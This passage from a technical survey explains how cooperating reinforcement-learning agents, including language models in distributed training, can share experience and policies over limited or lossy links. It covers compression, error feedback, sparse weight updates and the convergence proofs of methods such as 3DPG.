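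Without a bandwidth limit, both kinds of sharing beat independent training in all four scenarios, with ten runs per method. Centralised training, in which all agents trained one shared model and policy, did better than sharing in the two scenarios where two agents fight a single enemy, but worse in the two with equal armies. Zeng and Zhang suspect that the single shared policy made all the soldiers in those armies move in unison.

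In two of the scenarios, they also tried target shares from 0.01 to 0.5. A share of 0.01 to 0.05 was usually enough, and sending everything was not reliably better. In the scenario with two agents against one, they report that performance peaked at about 0.01 for experience and 0.05 for imagined sequences, but they use 0.05 for both in the final comparison, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Sending both kinds at once added little.

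These shares count items rather than bits, so they understate how much data the imagined sequences require. Each sequence covers 15 steps and includes the model's internal state at every step. If that state has 256 numbers, the width of the networks' hidden layers, one sequence contains at least 3,840 numbers, nearly as many as a whole filter policy. Real experience is probably the better choice on a tight link. Imagined sequences also rely on the agents' internal states having the same meaning, and separately trained networks are hard to average for a similar reason.

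### Summaries that stay the same size

In some problems, an agent can replace all its records with a summary that keeps everything the learner needs. The standard example is the linear bandit, a learning problem in which each action earns an immediate reward and doesn't affect later states. A list x of d numbers describes each action, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights θ.

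To estimate θ by least squares, a learner needs only two totals over its records:

W = Σ x xᵀ and U = Σ x y

Here y is the reward, W is a d×d table, and U is a list of d numbers. The estimate of θ is W⁻¹U, usually with a small constant added to the diagonal of W. Suppose an agent tries x = (1, 0) and gets a reward of 2, then tries x = (1, 1) and gets a reward of 5. Then W has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), U is (7, 5), and the estimate is (2, 3), which reproduces both rewards. W and U contain six numbers in total, and this doesn't change as the agent adds more records.

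A server can add up the summaries from different agents and get exactly the estimate it would have got from all the raw records. A raw record takes d + 1 numbers and a summary takes d² + d, so a summary is the same size as d records and smaller than any larger batch. For ten features, a summary takes 110 numbers, or 65 if the agent leaves out the duplicate entries in the symmetric matrix W.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Bandit Learning*, used these totals in a method called DisLinUCB. An agent asks for an exchange when its new records have made W grow enough since the last exchange, and the longer it has been, the less growth is needed. They proved that M agents come close to the performance of one agent that makes all the choices, while the total number of values sent grows as M^1.5 d³ and doesn't depend on T, the number of time steps. If every agent immediately sends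 every record to all the others, the total grows as M² d T. For ten agents and ten features over a month of one-second steps, the formulas give about 32,000 and 2.6 billion values, leaving out constants.

If the available actions never change, a server can assign them to the agents, so it already has x. The agents then send back only average rewards, and the server broadcasts its estimate of θ.

When there are many features, the d×d table makes messages large. *Scaling Federated Linear Contextual Bandits via Sketching* (2026) replaces it with a compressed version of about l×d numbers, where l is smaller than d. With 1,000 features and l = 50, the message shrinks from a million numbers to about 50,000. The guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on what the compression drops, so the method suits data that varies mostly in a few directions.

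*Distributed Linear Bandits under Communication Constraints* (2022) measures communication in bits, over links that carry a fixed number of bits per use. Wang and colleagues also converted their method's communication to bits, which added only a logarithmic factor.

Running totals also tolerate lost messages well. If each agent sends its total since the beginning, a new total replaces the old one, just as a new policy does, so the next total to arrive makes up for any that were lost. DisLinUCB sends only what is new since the last exchange, so it would need reliable delivery.

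The approach also works for part of reinforcement learning. An agent that evaluates a fixed policy with linear estimates needs the totals Σ x (x − γx′)ᵀ and Σ x r, where x and x′ describe the current and next situations. These are again d×d and d numbers. The approach doesn't work for Q-learning, because the best next action changes as the estimates improve, and the new best action for each old record can't be worked out from a total. It also doesn't work for neural networks, because their features change during training. The filter agents use neural networks, so sending individual tuples is still the practical choice for them.

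### Language models that cannot average their parameters

Language models from different developers have different sizes and structures, so their parameters can't be sensibly averaged. They also have different tokenizers, which split text into the pieces a model reads and writes. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) trained such models side by side on the same questions and compared three things the models could exchange.

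The models are trained with a policy gradient. Each model writes five answers to a question, a program checks them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that scored above the group's average.

In the first arrangement, models trained directly on each other's answers. This requires importance weights, which depend on the probability that the model that wrote the answer assigned to each token. Two models may split the same word into different numbers of tokens, so Liu and colleagues add up the writing model's log probabilities over the word and divide the sum evenly among the receiving model's tokens. Without the correction, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model reached a final accuracy of 58 per cent instead of 69.

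Even corrected weights cause problems when models differ. Between two related Qwen models, 11 per cent of whole answers had a weight outside 0.8 to 1.2, compared with 70 per cent between a Qwen model and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Direct sharing gave the pair lower average accuracy than separate training.

In the second arrangement, models exchanged only scores. Each model compared the scores of its own answers with the average across all the models, so a correct answer to an easy question counted for less. This was stable and sometimes helped slightly, but a model that got all five answers wrong still had no correct one to learn from.

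In the third arrangement, when all of a model's own answers to a question were wrong and another model had a correct one, the model also trained on that correct answer, with a small weight. Accuracy on maths problems rose by 17.9 per cent for one model and 25.3 per cent for the other, compared with 16.9 and 21.5 per cent when each trained alone. In tests that added science and common-sense questions, a Llama model and a Ministral model scored 10 to 30 percentage points higher on several datasets than when they trained separately.

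In a sample of 256 questions, each model needed help with only six to nine. The borrowed answers came to about 21,000 pieces of text, while sharing all answers meant processing 3.2 million. A control experiment suggests that timing matters too. When Liu and colleagues trained the models separately and only afterwards on all of each other's correct answers, the models scored 7 to 8 points lower than with separate training alone.

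Liu and colleagues trained each configuration once, so a gain of one point could be chance. Their models also shared one machine, so the results don't show how well the method works over a slow or lossy link. The selection rule is still useful for other agents because it starts from the receiver's needs, which SUPER can only estimate. An inlet agent could regularly broadcast a short list of the flows and levels at which it performs badly, and the other agents could send tuples only from those situations.

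## Making messages smaller and sending them less often

An agent that sends only its best tuples still has a large policy to send. A filter policy has 4,544 parameters, so it takes as many bits as 4,544 valve settings at equal precision. At 32 bits per parameter, it fills 8 slots that could have carried data. An agent can reduce this load by shortening the message or by sending it only when the policy has changed enough to matter.

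### Fewer bits per number

Quantisation rounds each number to one of a small set of levels. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, they are 0.0078 apart, and rounding moves a parameter by at most 0.0039. At 8 bits per parameter, the filter policy shrinks to 36,352 bits and fits in 2 slots. The rounding errors partly cancel when a network unit sums its inputs, so a unit that adds up 64 inputs of size 1 would typically be off by about 0.02.

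Agents can round tuples too. An 8-bit valve setting is accurate to within 0.2 per cent of the valve's range, which is probably more precise than the valve itself. If policies and tuples both shrink fourfold, policies arrive sooner, but sending a policy still uses as much of the channel as sending 4,544 settings. This ratio falls only if the policy tolerates coarser rounding than the tuples. In the landmark task of Redder and colleagues, rounding only the policy to a quarter of its bits would reduce the channel use of sending it from that of 33 tuples to that of 11.

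Rounding does little harm to a copy of a partner's policy, because agent 1 uses the copy only to look up agent 2's likely action. Rounding is riskier when agents average rounded parameters and continue training from the result. If training moves a parameter by 0.003 between two averages and the rounding levels are 0.0078 apart, the parameter rounds back to the level where it started and the change is lost. The same can happen in every round. *Model-Free Learning for the Linear Quadratic Regulator over Rate-Limited Channels* (2024) studies a linear control problem where the gradient travels over a limited channel, and notes that the robustness of policy gradient methods to such distortions had received little attention.

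### Sending the largest changes and keeping the rest

Error feedback prevents small changes from disappearing. The sender keeps whatever it left out of a message and adds it to the next one. This works for rounding and for top-k sparsification, in which an agent sends only the k largest entries of an update.

Suppose an agent has three parameters, every training step produces the update (1.0, 0.4, 0.3), and the link carries one entry per step:

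| Step | Update plus what the agent kept | Sent | Kept for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 for parameter 1 | (0, 0.4, 0.3) |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 for parameter 1 | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| 3 | (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) | 1.2 for parameter 2 | (1.0, 0, 0.9) |
| 4 | (2.0, 0.4, 1.2) | 2.0 for parameter 1 | (0, 0.4, 1.2) |
| 5 | (1.0, 0.8, 1.5) | 1.5 for parameter 3 | (1.0, 0.8, 0) |

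After five steps the agent has sent (4.0, 1.2, 1.5) and still holds (1.0, 0.8, 0), which add up to the full change of (5.0, 2.0, 1.5). Without error feedback it would have sent 1.0 for parameter 1 at every step and never sent a change for the other two.

A more extreme method sends only the sign of each entry, which takes one bit. On its own, this can push a parameter the wrong way. If the updates are −1, −1, −1 and +4, the total is +1, but the signs add up to −2. With error feedback, the agent sends +1 for the last update and adds the remaining 3 to the next one.

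### What the theory guarantees

Mitra, Pappas and Hassani (2023), in *Temporal Difference Learning with Compressed Updates*, proved that error feedback works for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the return of a fixed policy from the gap between successive predictions. In their setting, M agents follow the same policy in copies of the same environment, and the estimates are weighted sums of K features. At each step, agent i computes its update g_i and sends

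h_i = Q(e_i + g_i)

to a server, where Q is the compression and e_i is what the agent has kept. It then sets e_i to e_i + g_i − h_i. The server moves the shared parameters by α times the average of the h_i and sends them back. The compression can be any rule that satisfies

‖Q(x) − x‖² ≤ (1 − 1/δ) ‖x‖²

A δ of 1 means no loss. Sending the k largest of K entries gives δ = K/k.

After T steps, leaving out constants, the expected squared error is at most a start-up error that shrinks geometrically, plus

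α τ σ² / (ω (1 − γ) M) + α² δ max(δ, τ) σ² / (ω² (1 − γ)²)

Here σ measures the noise, τ is roughly how many steps pass before the starting state stops mattering, and ω is larger when the features are easier to tell apart. Compression appears only in the last term, which contains α². For a small enough step size, the middle term dominates and falls as 1/M, as it would without compression. Mitra and colleagues conclude that an agent can send a single entry per step and still get the full linear speed-up.

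That conclusion applies to the long run, because the last term drops below the middle one only once α is small relative to 1/(M δ²). The time this takes grows with δ², so cutting the entries sent from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 makes it about a hundred times longer. The guarantee covers only the upload, since the server returns the full parameters at every step. Mitra and colleagues extended their single-agent result to some forms of Q-learning with linear features, but not to neural networks.

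The simulations used a 100-state environment and averaged results over 30 trials. With ten features, sign compression without error feedback could make almost no progress. With error feedback, its error curve nearly matched the curve for uncompressed updates, although each update took about 10 bits instead of several hundred.

For the filter policy, the methods so far give these message sizes:

| Message | Bits | Same size as this many 32-bit valve settings |
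|---|---|---|
| Full policy, 32 bits per parameter | 145,408 | 4,544 |
| Full policy, 8 bits per parameter | 36,352 | 1,136 |
| Signs of one update, with a common scale | 4,576 | 143 |
| Largest 1 per cent of one update, with positions | 2,025 | 63 |

The messages in the last two rows contain changes to the policy, not the full policy. The receiver adds these changes together, so if one is lost, its copy of the policy stays wrong.

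The filter agents can avoid this by sending the current values of the chosen parameters instead of the differences, so the next message about a parameter corrects any earlier loss. Agent 2 then keeps a record of the version agent 1 has confirmed and sends the parameters that differ most from it. This record serves the same purpose as error feedback, because a parameter that agent 2 leaves out still differs from the confirmed version until agent 2 sends it.

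Agents can also send one block of the network at a time, which saves most of the bits needed to identify which parameters are being sent. In *Communication-Efficient Soft Actor-Critic Policy Collaboration via Regulated Segment Mixture* (2023), connected vehicles exchange segments of their policy networks with their neighbours. Each vehicle uses only the segments that help its own policy, so some of the traffic brings no benefit.

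### Weight updates in language-model training

Policy parameters and experience data differ most in size in reinforcement learning for large language models. Trainer machines improve the model, while inference workers use it to generate answers. Every worker needs a copy of the latest weights, and the trainers need the answers. When the two groups are in different data centres, the weights and answers have to cross an ordinary network.

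*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on computers volunteered by contributors around the world. Sending the 62 GB of weights to all workers took 14 minutes on average. The trainers needed 4,096 answers from the workers per step. If every answer had reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, the text would have totaled about half a gigabyte, so one copy of the weights was at least as large as 480,000 answers.

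Jaghouar and colleagues avoided waiting for new weights by letting workers continue with old ones while the new ones were being sent, so the trainers learned from answers that were two steps out of date. In a test with a smaller model, the reward curve was about the same with delays of up to four steps as with no delay.

More recent systems send far fewer weights because most of the workers' weights do not change in a typical training step. Trainers store weights as 32-bit numbers, but workers usually run them in BF16, a 16-bit format whose values are more widely spaced. Near 0.1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0005 apart. With a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight near 0.1 changes to the next BF16 value in only about 0.6 per cent of steps. Until then, the workers' copy stays the same while the trainer's 32-bit copy accumulates the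 small changes, which is a form of error feedback.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, studied five models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next, even though nearly all gradients were non-zero. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models over the public internet and sent only the changed values. Updates averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB, and the workers' weights matched the trainer's bit for bit.

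Sending the positions of the changed weights also reduces the saving here. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a share ρ of the weights changes, and each change takes 2 bytes for the value and 4 for the position, the message is 1/(3ρ) times smaller than the full weights, or 54 times smaller at ρ = 0.62 per cent. Storing the gaps between positions and compressing the values raises the factor to about 100. The paper reports factors of 60 to 101 across models from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

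The share of weights that change per training step depends heavily on the number format. In one training run, it was 0.61 per cent in BF16, 2.4 per cent in FP16, which has finer levels, and 0.07 per cent in the 8-bit format FP8. Skipping unchanged blocks of the network would save little, because about 95 per cent of blocks contained at least one changed weight.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale in *NeMo-DCR*. A full copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 87.5 minutes to move between two cloud regions. In six models, they found that 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of weights changed per step. Even in tests where 3 or 5 per cent changed, their updates arrived 12 to 40 times faster than a full copy over the same storage service.

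Their design also shows how the encoding affects recovery from failures. For most weights, the trainer sends a mask that marks which bits to flip, because masks compress better than new values. But applying the same mask twice restores the old weight, and a worker that failed halfway through an update can't tell which masks it has already applied. The trainer therefore sends that worker the new values, which it can safely write any number of times. Agents that resend messages over a lossy link face the same choice between smaller messages and messages that are safe to apply twice.

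For a run like INTELLECT-2, a hundredfold reduction would shrink the weights to about 0.6 GB. One policy update would then be about as large as 4,800 of the longest answers, which is close to the number the trainers need for one step, so weights and data would take similar shares of the link.

Small policies trained from scratch do not get this saving. With a learning rate of 0.001, a common choice for small networks, a weight near 0.1 moves by about two BF16 levels per step, so nearly every weight changes. Agents that filter their updates would have to leave out changes that matter, as top-k does, and rely on error feedback.

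Miahi and Belilovsky did something similar for trainers that average with each other. Four trainers each took several steps alone, then sent only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 weight and kept the rest for the next round. Each sent 3.6 to 5.2 per cent of the values per round. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced a message from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB. Learning was sometimes slower at first, while the small unsent changes built up, but the difference in final accuracy on maths problems was within the variation between seeds for all four models.

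### Sending scores and random seeds

Agents can avoid sending parameters altogether if each can work out what the others tried. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used this trick in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. All agents start with the same parameters θ and agree on a list of random seeds, the numbers that determine what a random generator produces. Agent i uses its seed to generate a noise vector ε_i, runs the policy θ + σ ε_i for an episode, and sends only its total reward F_i. Every agent then regenerates all the noise vectors from the seeds and computes

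θ ← θ + α / (n σ) · Σ F_i ε_i

where n is the number of agents, σ sets the size of the noise and α is the step size.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and σ is 0.1. Agent 1 draws the noise (1, −1) and scores 12, while agent 2 draws (−1, 1) and scores 8. The agents send each other only these scores. The noise vectors, weighted by score, sum to (4, −4), and dividing by nσ = 0.2 gives (20, −20). With α = 0.001, both agents move their parameters by (0.02, −0.02), in the direction agent 1 tried.

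A policy update therefore requires sending one score per agent, whatever the size of the network, which is less data than a single tuple from the separate filters. On the shared filter, both agents receive the same reward, so in principle each could update an exact copy of the other's policy without any messages.

The method reduces communication but needs more experience, because each episode yields only one number to guide thousands of parameters and the agents make no use of the individual tuples. It therefore suits a fast simulator much better than a filter that produces one record per second. Lost messages are also a problem, because an agent that misses one score computes a different update from the others, and all its later updates start from the wrong parameters. The agents need reliable delivery of scores, or an occasional full copy of the parameters to bring them back into agreement.

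### Sending only when something has changed

With an event trigger, an agent sends a message only if it differs enough from the last one it sent. *Communication-Efficient Policy Gradient Methods for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies this to agents that send gradients to a server. When an agent skips an upload, the server reuses the last gradient that agent sent.

In *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) let agents learn when to send. A small network compares the current message with the last one sent and decides whether to transmit, while receivers keep using the last message they got. The researchers converted the bandwidth limit into a cap on how often each agent may send, roughly the channel's capacity divided by the traffic if every agent sent at every step. Training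 penalizes each transmission, raising or lowering the penalty until the agents stay under the cap. The messages contained encoded observations for choosing actions, but the cap also works for policies. On the water-filter link at λ = 1/32, an agent that sent nothing else could send a 32-bit policy about every four minutes.

Agent 2 could decide when to send a policy update by running its current policy and the version agent 1 has on a few hundred recorded states, and sending the update when the valve settings differ by more than, say, 0.05 on average. The size of the parameter change is a poor trigger, because two networks with quite different parameters can behave alike. Comparing the policies' outputs takes computation but no bandwidth. The comparison should use the last version that agent 1 confirmed receiving, because if agent 2 assumes a lost message was delivered, it may not send another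 update for a long time.

A trigger makes agents send their policies less often but doesn't change the size of each policy. If it fires every 1,000 seconds, policy messages average 145 bits per second, compared with 32 for the valve settings. As the agents settle on their policies, the trigger fires less often, while new valve settings keep arriving every second.

### Why old samples stop being useful

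Agents that learn by policy gradient can't simply wait longer between exchanges. *Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication Constraints* (Xiong and Singh, 2026) studies this problem in a setting where a shared buffer stores all actions and rewards, and agents can read it only in a communication round. Between rounds, agents keep updating their policies on old samples, corrected with importance weights.

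Those weights become less reliable with every update. Suppose a partner opened its valve 10 per cent of the time when the agents collected the samples and now opens it 90 per cent of the time. The weights are then 9 for an open valve and 0.11 for a closed one. By the usual measure (the number of samples divided by the average squared weight), 100 old samples are worth about 12 fresh ones. With two such partners the weights multiply, and 100 old samples are worth fewer than two fresh ones.

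Base policy prediction collects samples from the policies the agents expect to have later. Xiong and Singh use the natural policy gradient, which for a table of actions changes the probabilities by

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a) · exp(η ℓ(a, π_t))

where η is the learning rate and ℓ(a, π_t) is the average reward for action a given the other agents' current policies. To predict the policy t′ steps ahead, an agent assumes that ℓ will stay as it is:

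π̃_{t+t′}(a) ∝ π_t(a) · exp(η t′ ℓ(a, π_t))

In one communication round, the agents run a series of predicted policies and share the samples. Each later update uses the samples from the predicted policy closest to the current one.

For example, suppose an agent starts by choosing between two actions with equal probability, and η times the difference in reward is 0.2. The policy predicted for ten steps ahead chooses the better action with probability 0.88. If the difference shrinks so that the product averages 0.18 over those steps, the actual probability is 0.86. Samples from the starting policy would then need weights of 1.72 for the better action and 0.28 for the worse one, while samples from the predicted policy would need 0.97 and 1.19.

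The agents start a new round when the estimated reward of some action has drifted too far from its value at the last round, or when a maximum interval has passed. The main theorem covers potential games, in which one function captures how each agent's reward changes when that agent alone changes its policy, as in a team with a common reward. The algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than about ε by changing its policy alone. This takes on the order of 1/ε updates, and the maximum interval between rounds can grow as ε^(−1/4), so the number of rounds is on the order of ε^(−3/4). Each round takes on the order of ε^(−2) samples, so the total is on the order of ε^(−11/4) samples.

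An earlier method for the same kind of equilibrium needed on the order of ε^(−3) rounds and ε^(−3) samples. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is a million of each, compared with about 32 rounds and 316,000 samples for Xiong and Singh's method. Their proof assumes a clear gap between each agent's best and second-best actions throughout training. They also extended the result to cooperative tasks with several steps, where the number of rounds and samples depends on ε in the same way.

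In a simulated game with three agents with ten actions each, agents using the method communicated 10 times in 5,000 episodes and did as well as agents that communicated every episode. Ordinary importance weighting with 10 rounds did worse, though both methods collected 100 samples per round.

The harder tests used MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO with a shared critic, on two particle tasks and three StarCraft scenarios, with five seeds each. Standard MAPPO collects new data every 10 updates. With prediction, agents that collected data only every 100 updates learned more slowly but reached about the same final performance, while MAPPO without prediction failed to converge at that interval. In StarCraft, the agents switched to long intervals only after winning 30 per cent of their battles, so they still communicated frequently during the early, fast-changing part of training.

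Using fewer rounds does not necessarily cut the number of bits sent by as much, because a round with ten predicted policies can carry ten batches of samples. The method saves far more on policies than on data, since one exchange of policies now serves many more tuples while each tuple stays the same size. Agents also have to run policies they have not yet adopted. That is harmless in a simulator, but the filter agents would be trying out extrapolated valve settings on real equipment.

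## Checking that learning still converges when packets are lost

When agents send their policies less often, their partners work from older copies, and packet loss makes those copies older still. If agent 1 trains against an outlet policy that agent 2 stopped using ten minutes ago, agent 1's updates point in a slightly wrong direction. The size of this error depends on how far agent 2's policy has moved in those ten minutes, which in turn depends on agent 2's step size.

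### How wrong an old copy can be

Suppose that at step n, agent 1's copy of agent 2's policy is τ steps old. Redder and colleagues compare the update that agent 1 computes with this copy to the one it would compute with agent 2's current policy. If updates change smoothly with the partner's parameters, the two differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the old and current parameters. Agent 2 can't have moved further than the total length of the steps it has taken since it sent the copy. Each of those steps is at most the step size β(m) times G, the largest gradient. Together,

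error ≤ L G [β(n − τ) + … + β(n − 1)]

With several partners, the bounds add up.

In the earlier example, where the inlet should match the outlet, the critic is −(a₁ − a₂)². Its slope for agent 1 changes by 2 for every unit that a₂ moves, so L is 2. If a₂ moves by at most 0.001 per step and the copy is 50 steps old, a₂ is off by at most 0.05 and the slope by at most 0.1. With steps a tenth as large, both limits would be a tenth as large for a copy of the same age.

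Age therefore matters only through this sum. The water-filter agents used shrinking steps, with an actor step size that started at about 0.0009. From the schedule that Redder lists, the sum over the last 1,000 steps is:

| Training step | Shrinking steps, as in the filter runs | Constant steps of 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.91 |
| 50,000 | 0.0069 | 0.91 |

A copy that is 1,000 steps old can be about 75 times further from the current parameters at the start of training than at the end. These are worst cases, since real steps often cancel each other out.

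### How fast the age may grow

Shrinking the step size doesn't remove the error from stale copies if their age grows in proportion to the running time. Suppose the step size at step n is 1/n and the newest copy is always n/2 steps old. The step sizes since that copy was made then add up to about 0.69, however large n is, so the error never fades. If the copy's age stays below 1 per cent of the running time, the sum is at most about 0.01.

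Packet loss makes the age random, so the condition has to limit the chance of long delays. In *3DPG*, Redder and colleagues require one random variable τ̄ that acts as a ceiling for the ages of all policy copies:

P(age > m) ≤ P(τ̄ > m) for every m, at every step and for every pair of agents

The ceiling must also have a finite q-th moment for some q of at least 1, meaning that the average of τ̄^q is finite. With q = 1, the average age is bounded. A larger q makes very long delays rarer. The step size must then shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/q), with q below 2.

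The proof uses the Borel-Cantelli lemma, by which only finitely many of a sequence of events happen if their probabilities have a finite sum. Event n is that the age at step n exceeds ε n^(1/q), for some small ε. The probabilities add up to at most about E[τ̄^q]/ε^q, which is finite, so from some step on the age stays below ε n^(1/q). If the step size is c n^(−1/q), the step sizes over a period as long as the age add up to at most cε/(1 − ε) in the long run. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the error goes to zero.

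For a message that fits into one slot on a link with λ = 1/4, the average age is 4 slots. With q = 1 and ε = 0.01, the probabilities that the age exceeds 1 per cent of the running time at each step add up to 4/0.01 = 400, so this happens on average at only 400 steps of an endless run. The chance is about 6 per cent at step 1,000 and less than one in a trillion at step 10,000.

Large policies take much longer to reach this point. At λ = 1/32, if an agent sends filter policies back to back, its partner's copy is about 780 steps old on average. The same sum is then about 78,000, but the filter agents trained for only 50,000 steps. The argument gives little information about a run of that length, so the measured training curves are better evidence.

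The step sizes must add up to infinity, or the agents could stop before they reach a good policy. Their squares must add up to a finite number so that the random errors from sampling die out, which rules out n^(−1/2) and any schedule that shrinks more slowly. After a million steps, a 1/n schedule has reduced the step size by a factor of 1,000,000, and n^(−2/3) has reduced it by a factor of 10,000. A link with fewer very long delays allows a schedule that shrinks more slowly, so the agents keep learning at a useful speed for longer.

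### The age of stored data

Old joint tuples can be a poor sample of current situations, so the age of the replay buffer's oldest sample has to meet the same kind of condition. A buffer that never discards anything fails this condition because its oldest sample is as old as the run. A buffer of 20,000 tuples meets it if a steady third of all tuples arrives, since the buffer then covers about 60,000 steps however long the run lasts.

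The condition doesn't require individual tuples to arrive by a particular time, and the agents may receive tuples from different time steps. However, the proof in Redder's thesis assumes that the communication process is independent of what happens in the environment. Agents that send only their most surprising tuples break this assumption, because whether a tuple arrives then depends on its content. Robots that lose contact whenever their task takes them behind a wall also break it. The theorem doesn't cover these agents, though their learning may still converge.

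### Where the agents end up

The theorem in *3DPG* also requires that rewards and state transitions change continuously, that states and actions stay within bounds, and that the networks use smooth activation functions. The actor's and critic's step sizes must become equal in the long run.

Under these conditions, Redder and colleagues prove that every actor and critic converges to a stationary point, where its average update over the situations in that agent's own buffer is zero. The distribution of these situations also becomes stable, meaning that if the agents start from situations drawn from it and follow their final policies, the next situations have the same distribution. Earlier analyses often assumed that the training samples already came from such a distribution.

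If the actors' stationary points are local maxima, the agents have reached a local Nash equilibrium with respect to their learned critics, so no agent can raise its own critic's average estimate by slightly changing its policy. Redder and colleagues expect the noise in training to push agents away from other kinds of stationary point, but they did not prove this for 3DPG.

This guarantee is modest because a critic can be wrong about settings that the agents rarely tried. If the filter agents seldom opened the inlet fully in heavy flow, their critics might underestimate the value of that setting, and a mediocre pair of policies would still satisfy the theorem. Agents on a lossy link may also converge to a different equilibrium than they would on a perfect link.

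Redder gives a stronger version for policies that are weighted sums of fixed features. If the critics also have a special convex form with non-negative final weights, no change to an agent's own policy within that class, however large, can raise its critic's estimate.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, so an operator can't use it to estimate how long a run will take. The experiments also differed from the algorithm the theorem covers. They used target networks, slowly changing copies of the actor and critic that stabilise training, and the particle experiments used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step.

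### The assumption that parameters stay bounded

The bound on an old copy's error needs finite L and G, so the proof assumes that the parameters stay bounded. Redder and colleagues call this their strongest assumption. They defend it by saying that practitioners adjust a system until training looks stable, and then want to know where it will settle. This is reasonable for interpreting a run that has worked, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether a new run will work.

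Redder, Ramaswamy and Karl (2023), in *Stability and Convergence of Distributed Stochastic Approximations*, proved that the parameters stay bounded for a simpler class of algorithms with delayed information. Their proof requires the average update h(x) to change at most in proportion to changes in the parameters x, and to pull the parameters back when they are very large. One can check the second condition by computing h(cx)/c as c grows. For an update of 12 − 3θ, this gives 12/c − 3θ, which approaches −3θ and so pulls θ towards zero.

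Neural networks usually fail the first requirement because they multiply the weights of successive layers, so their updates can grow faster than the parameters. The result therefore doesn't remove the assumption from 3DPG. For some gradient methods, a penalty on large weights is enough to provide the pull.

The same paper weakened the condition on age, so that with step sizes of 1/n, any finite positive moment is enough, even if the average age is infinite. This works because a copy's age grows by at most one per step. If only the average square root of the age is finite, Borel-Cantelli limits the age at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Around step 1,000,000, these checkpoints are about 2,000 steps apart, so the age can grow by only 0.2 per cent of the running time between them.

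### Which channels qualify

Independent packet loss meets the conditions. If each slot succeeds with probability λ > 0, the chance that the latest received one-slot message is more than m slots old is (1 − λ)^m. This decays geometrically in m, so every moment of the message's age is finite.

Bursty links qualify if the dependence between distant slots fades. Redder measures the dependence with the mixing coefficient α(m), which is the largest value of

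|P(A and B) − P(A) P(B)|

for any event A up to some slot and any event B at least m slots later. It is zero if the past says nothing about the future. He proved that the age has a finite p-th moment if the sum of m^(p−1) α(m) over all m is finite. Every window of some fixed length must also have at least some minimum chance of a success.

The proof divides a long wait into blocks separated by gaps. The wait lasts only if every block fails. If the gaps are long enough for the dependence between blocks to fade, the probability that all the blocks fail is close to the product of their individual failure probabilities, and the mixing coefficient bounds the difference.

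| Link | Dependence at distance m | Step sizes that the theory allows |
|---|---|---|
| Independent loss | None | n^(−1/q) for any q from 1 to just under 2 |
| Two-state bursty link | Shrinks by a fixed percentage per slot | The same |
| Slowly fading dependence | Falls as m^(−1.2) | n^(−1/q) for q below 1.2 |
| Very slowly fading dependence | Falls as m^(−0.5) | 1/n |
| One coin toss decides everything | Stays at 1/4 | No guarantee |

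On the bursty link described earlier, with good runs of 100 slots and bad runs of 300, the dependence falls by about 1.3 per cent per slot, so about a quarter is left after 100 slots and about a thousandth after 500. The link qualifies, even though policies sent over it can take hundreds of slots to arrive.

The last row is Redder's counterexample. A single fair coin toss before training decides whether all transmissions succeed or all fail. Each slot succeeds with probability 1/2, so the link has the same λ as a good independent link. But with probability 1/2, agent 1 never receives a policy, and the age of its initial copy equals the running time. Any two slots, however far apart, both succeed with probability 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were independent.

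An installation fault is a real example of this. If half of all buildings have the antenna behind a steel door, the average λ across buildings doesn't describe the link in any one of them, so agents have to test their own link. A short test can't tell a permanent fault from a very long burst of losses. Redder suggests that agents exchange pilot signals, then apply a statistical test by Khaleghi and Lugosi that uses a single recorded sequence to decide whether the dependence fades fast enough.

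The gaps between deliveries are also useful to record. If the gaps are independent, the age has a finite p-th moment only if the gaps have a finite (p + 1)-th moment, because a randomly chosen time is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. A finite average age therefore requires gaps with finite variance.

### Agents that interfere with each other

When several agents share a radio channel, their own decisions to transmit cause some of the losses. Agents that respond to old information by transmitting more can create lasting dependence. Redder's channel-access protocol limits this by alternating between two phases.

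In the first phase, each agent transmits with probability

1 / (1 + exp(1/r − 1/q))

Here r is the average age of the information that an agent's neighbours hold directly from it, and q is the average age of the information the agent holds from all other agents. The protocol caps each age and subtracts 1 from the average. An agent with r = 8 and q = 2 transmits 59 per cent of the time, and one with r = 2 and q = 8 transmits 41 per cent of the time. An agent therefore transmits more often when its neighbours have heard little from it, and less often when it has heard little from others, because interference from its own transmissions may be the cause.

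In the second phase, the agents follow a fixed or purely random schedule that ignores age, which breaks the chain of dependence. A single backup slot separates the phases. In that slot, an agent stays silent with probability δ and otherwise transmits if a neighbour has waited too long.

Redder proved that every moment of the age is then finite, provided that the effect of the network's starting state decays exponentially. Each link the agents rely on must also work at least occasionally when no other agent is transmitting. Agents can relay information, so not every pair needs a direct link.

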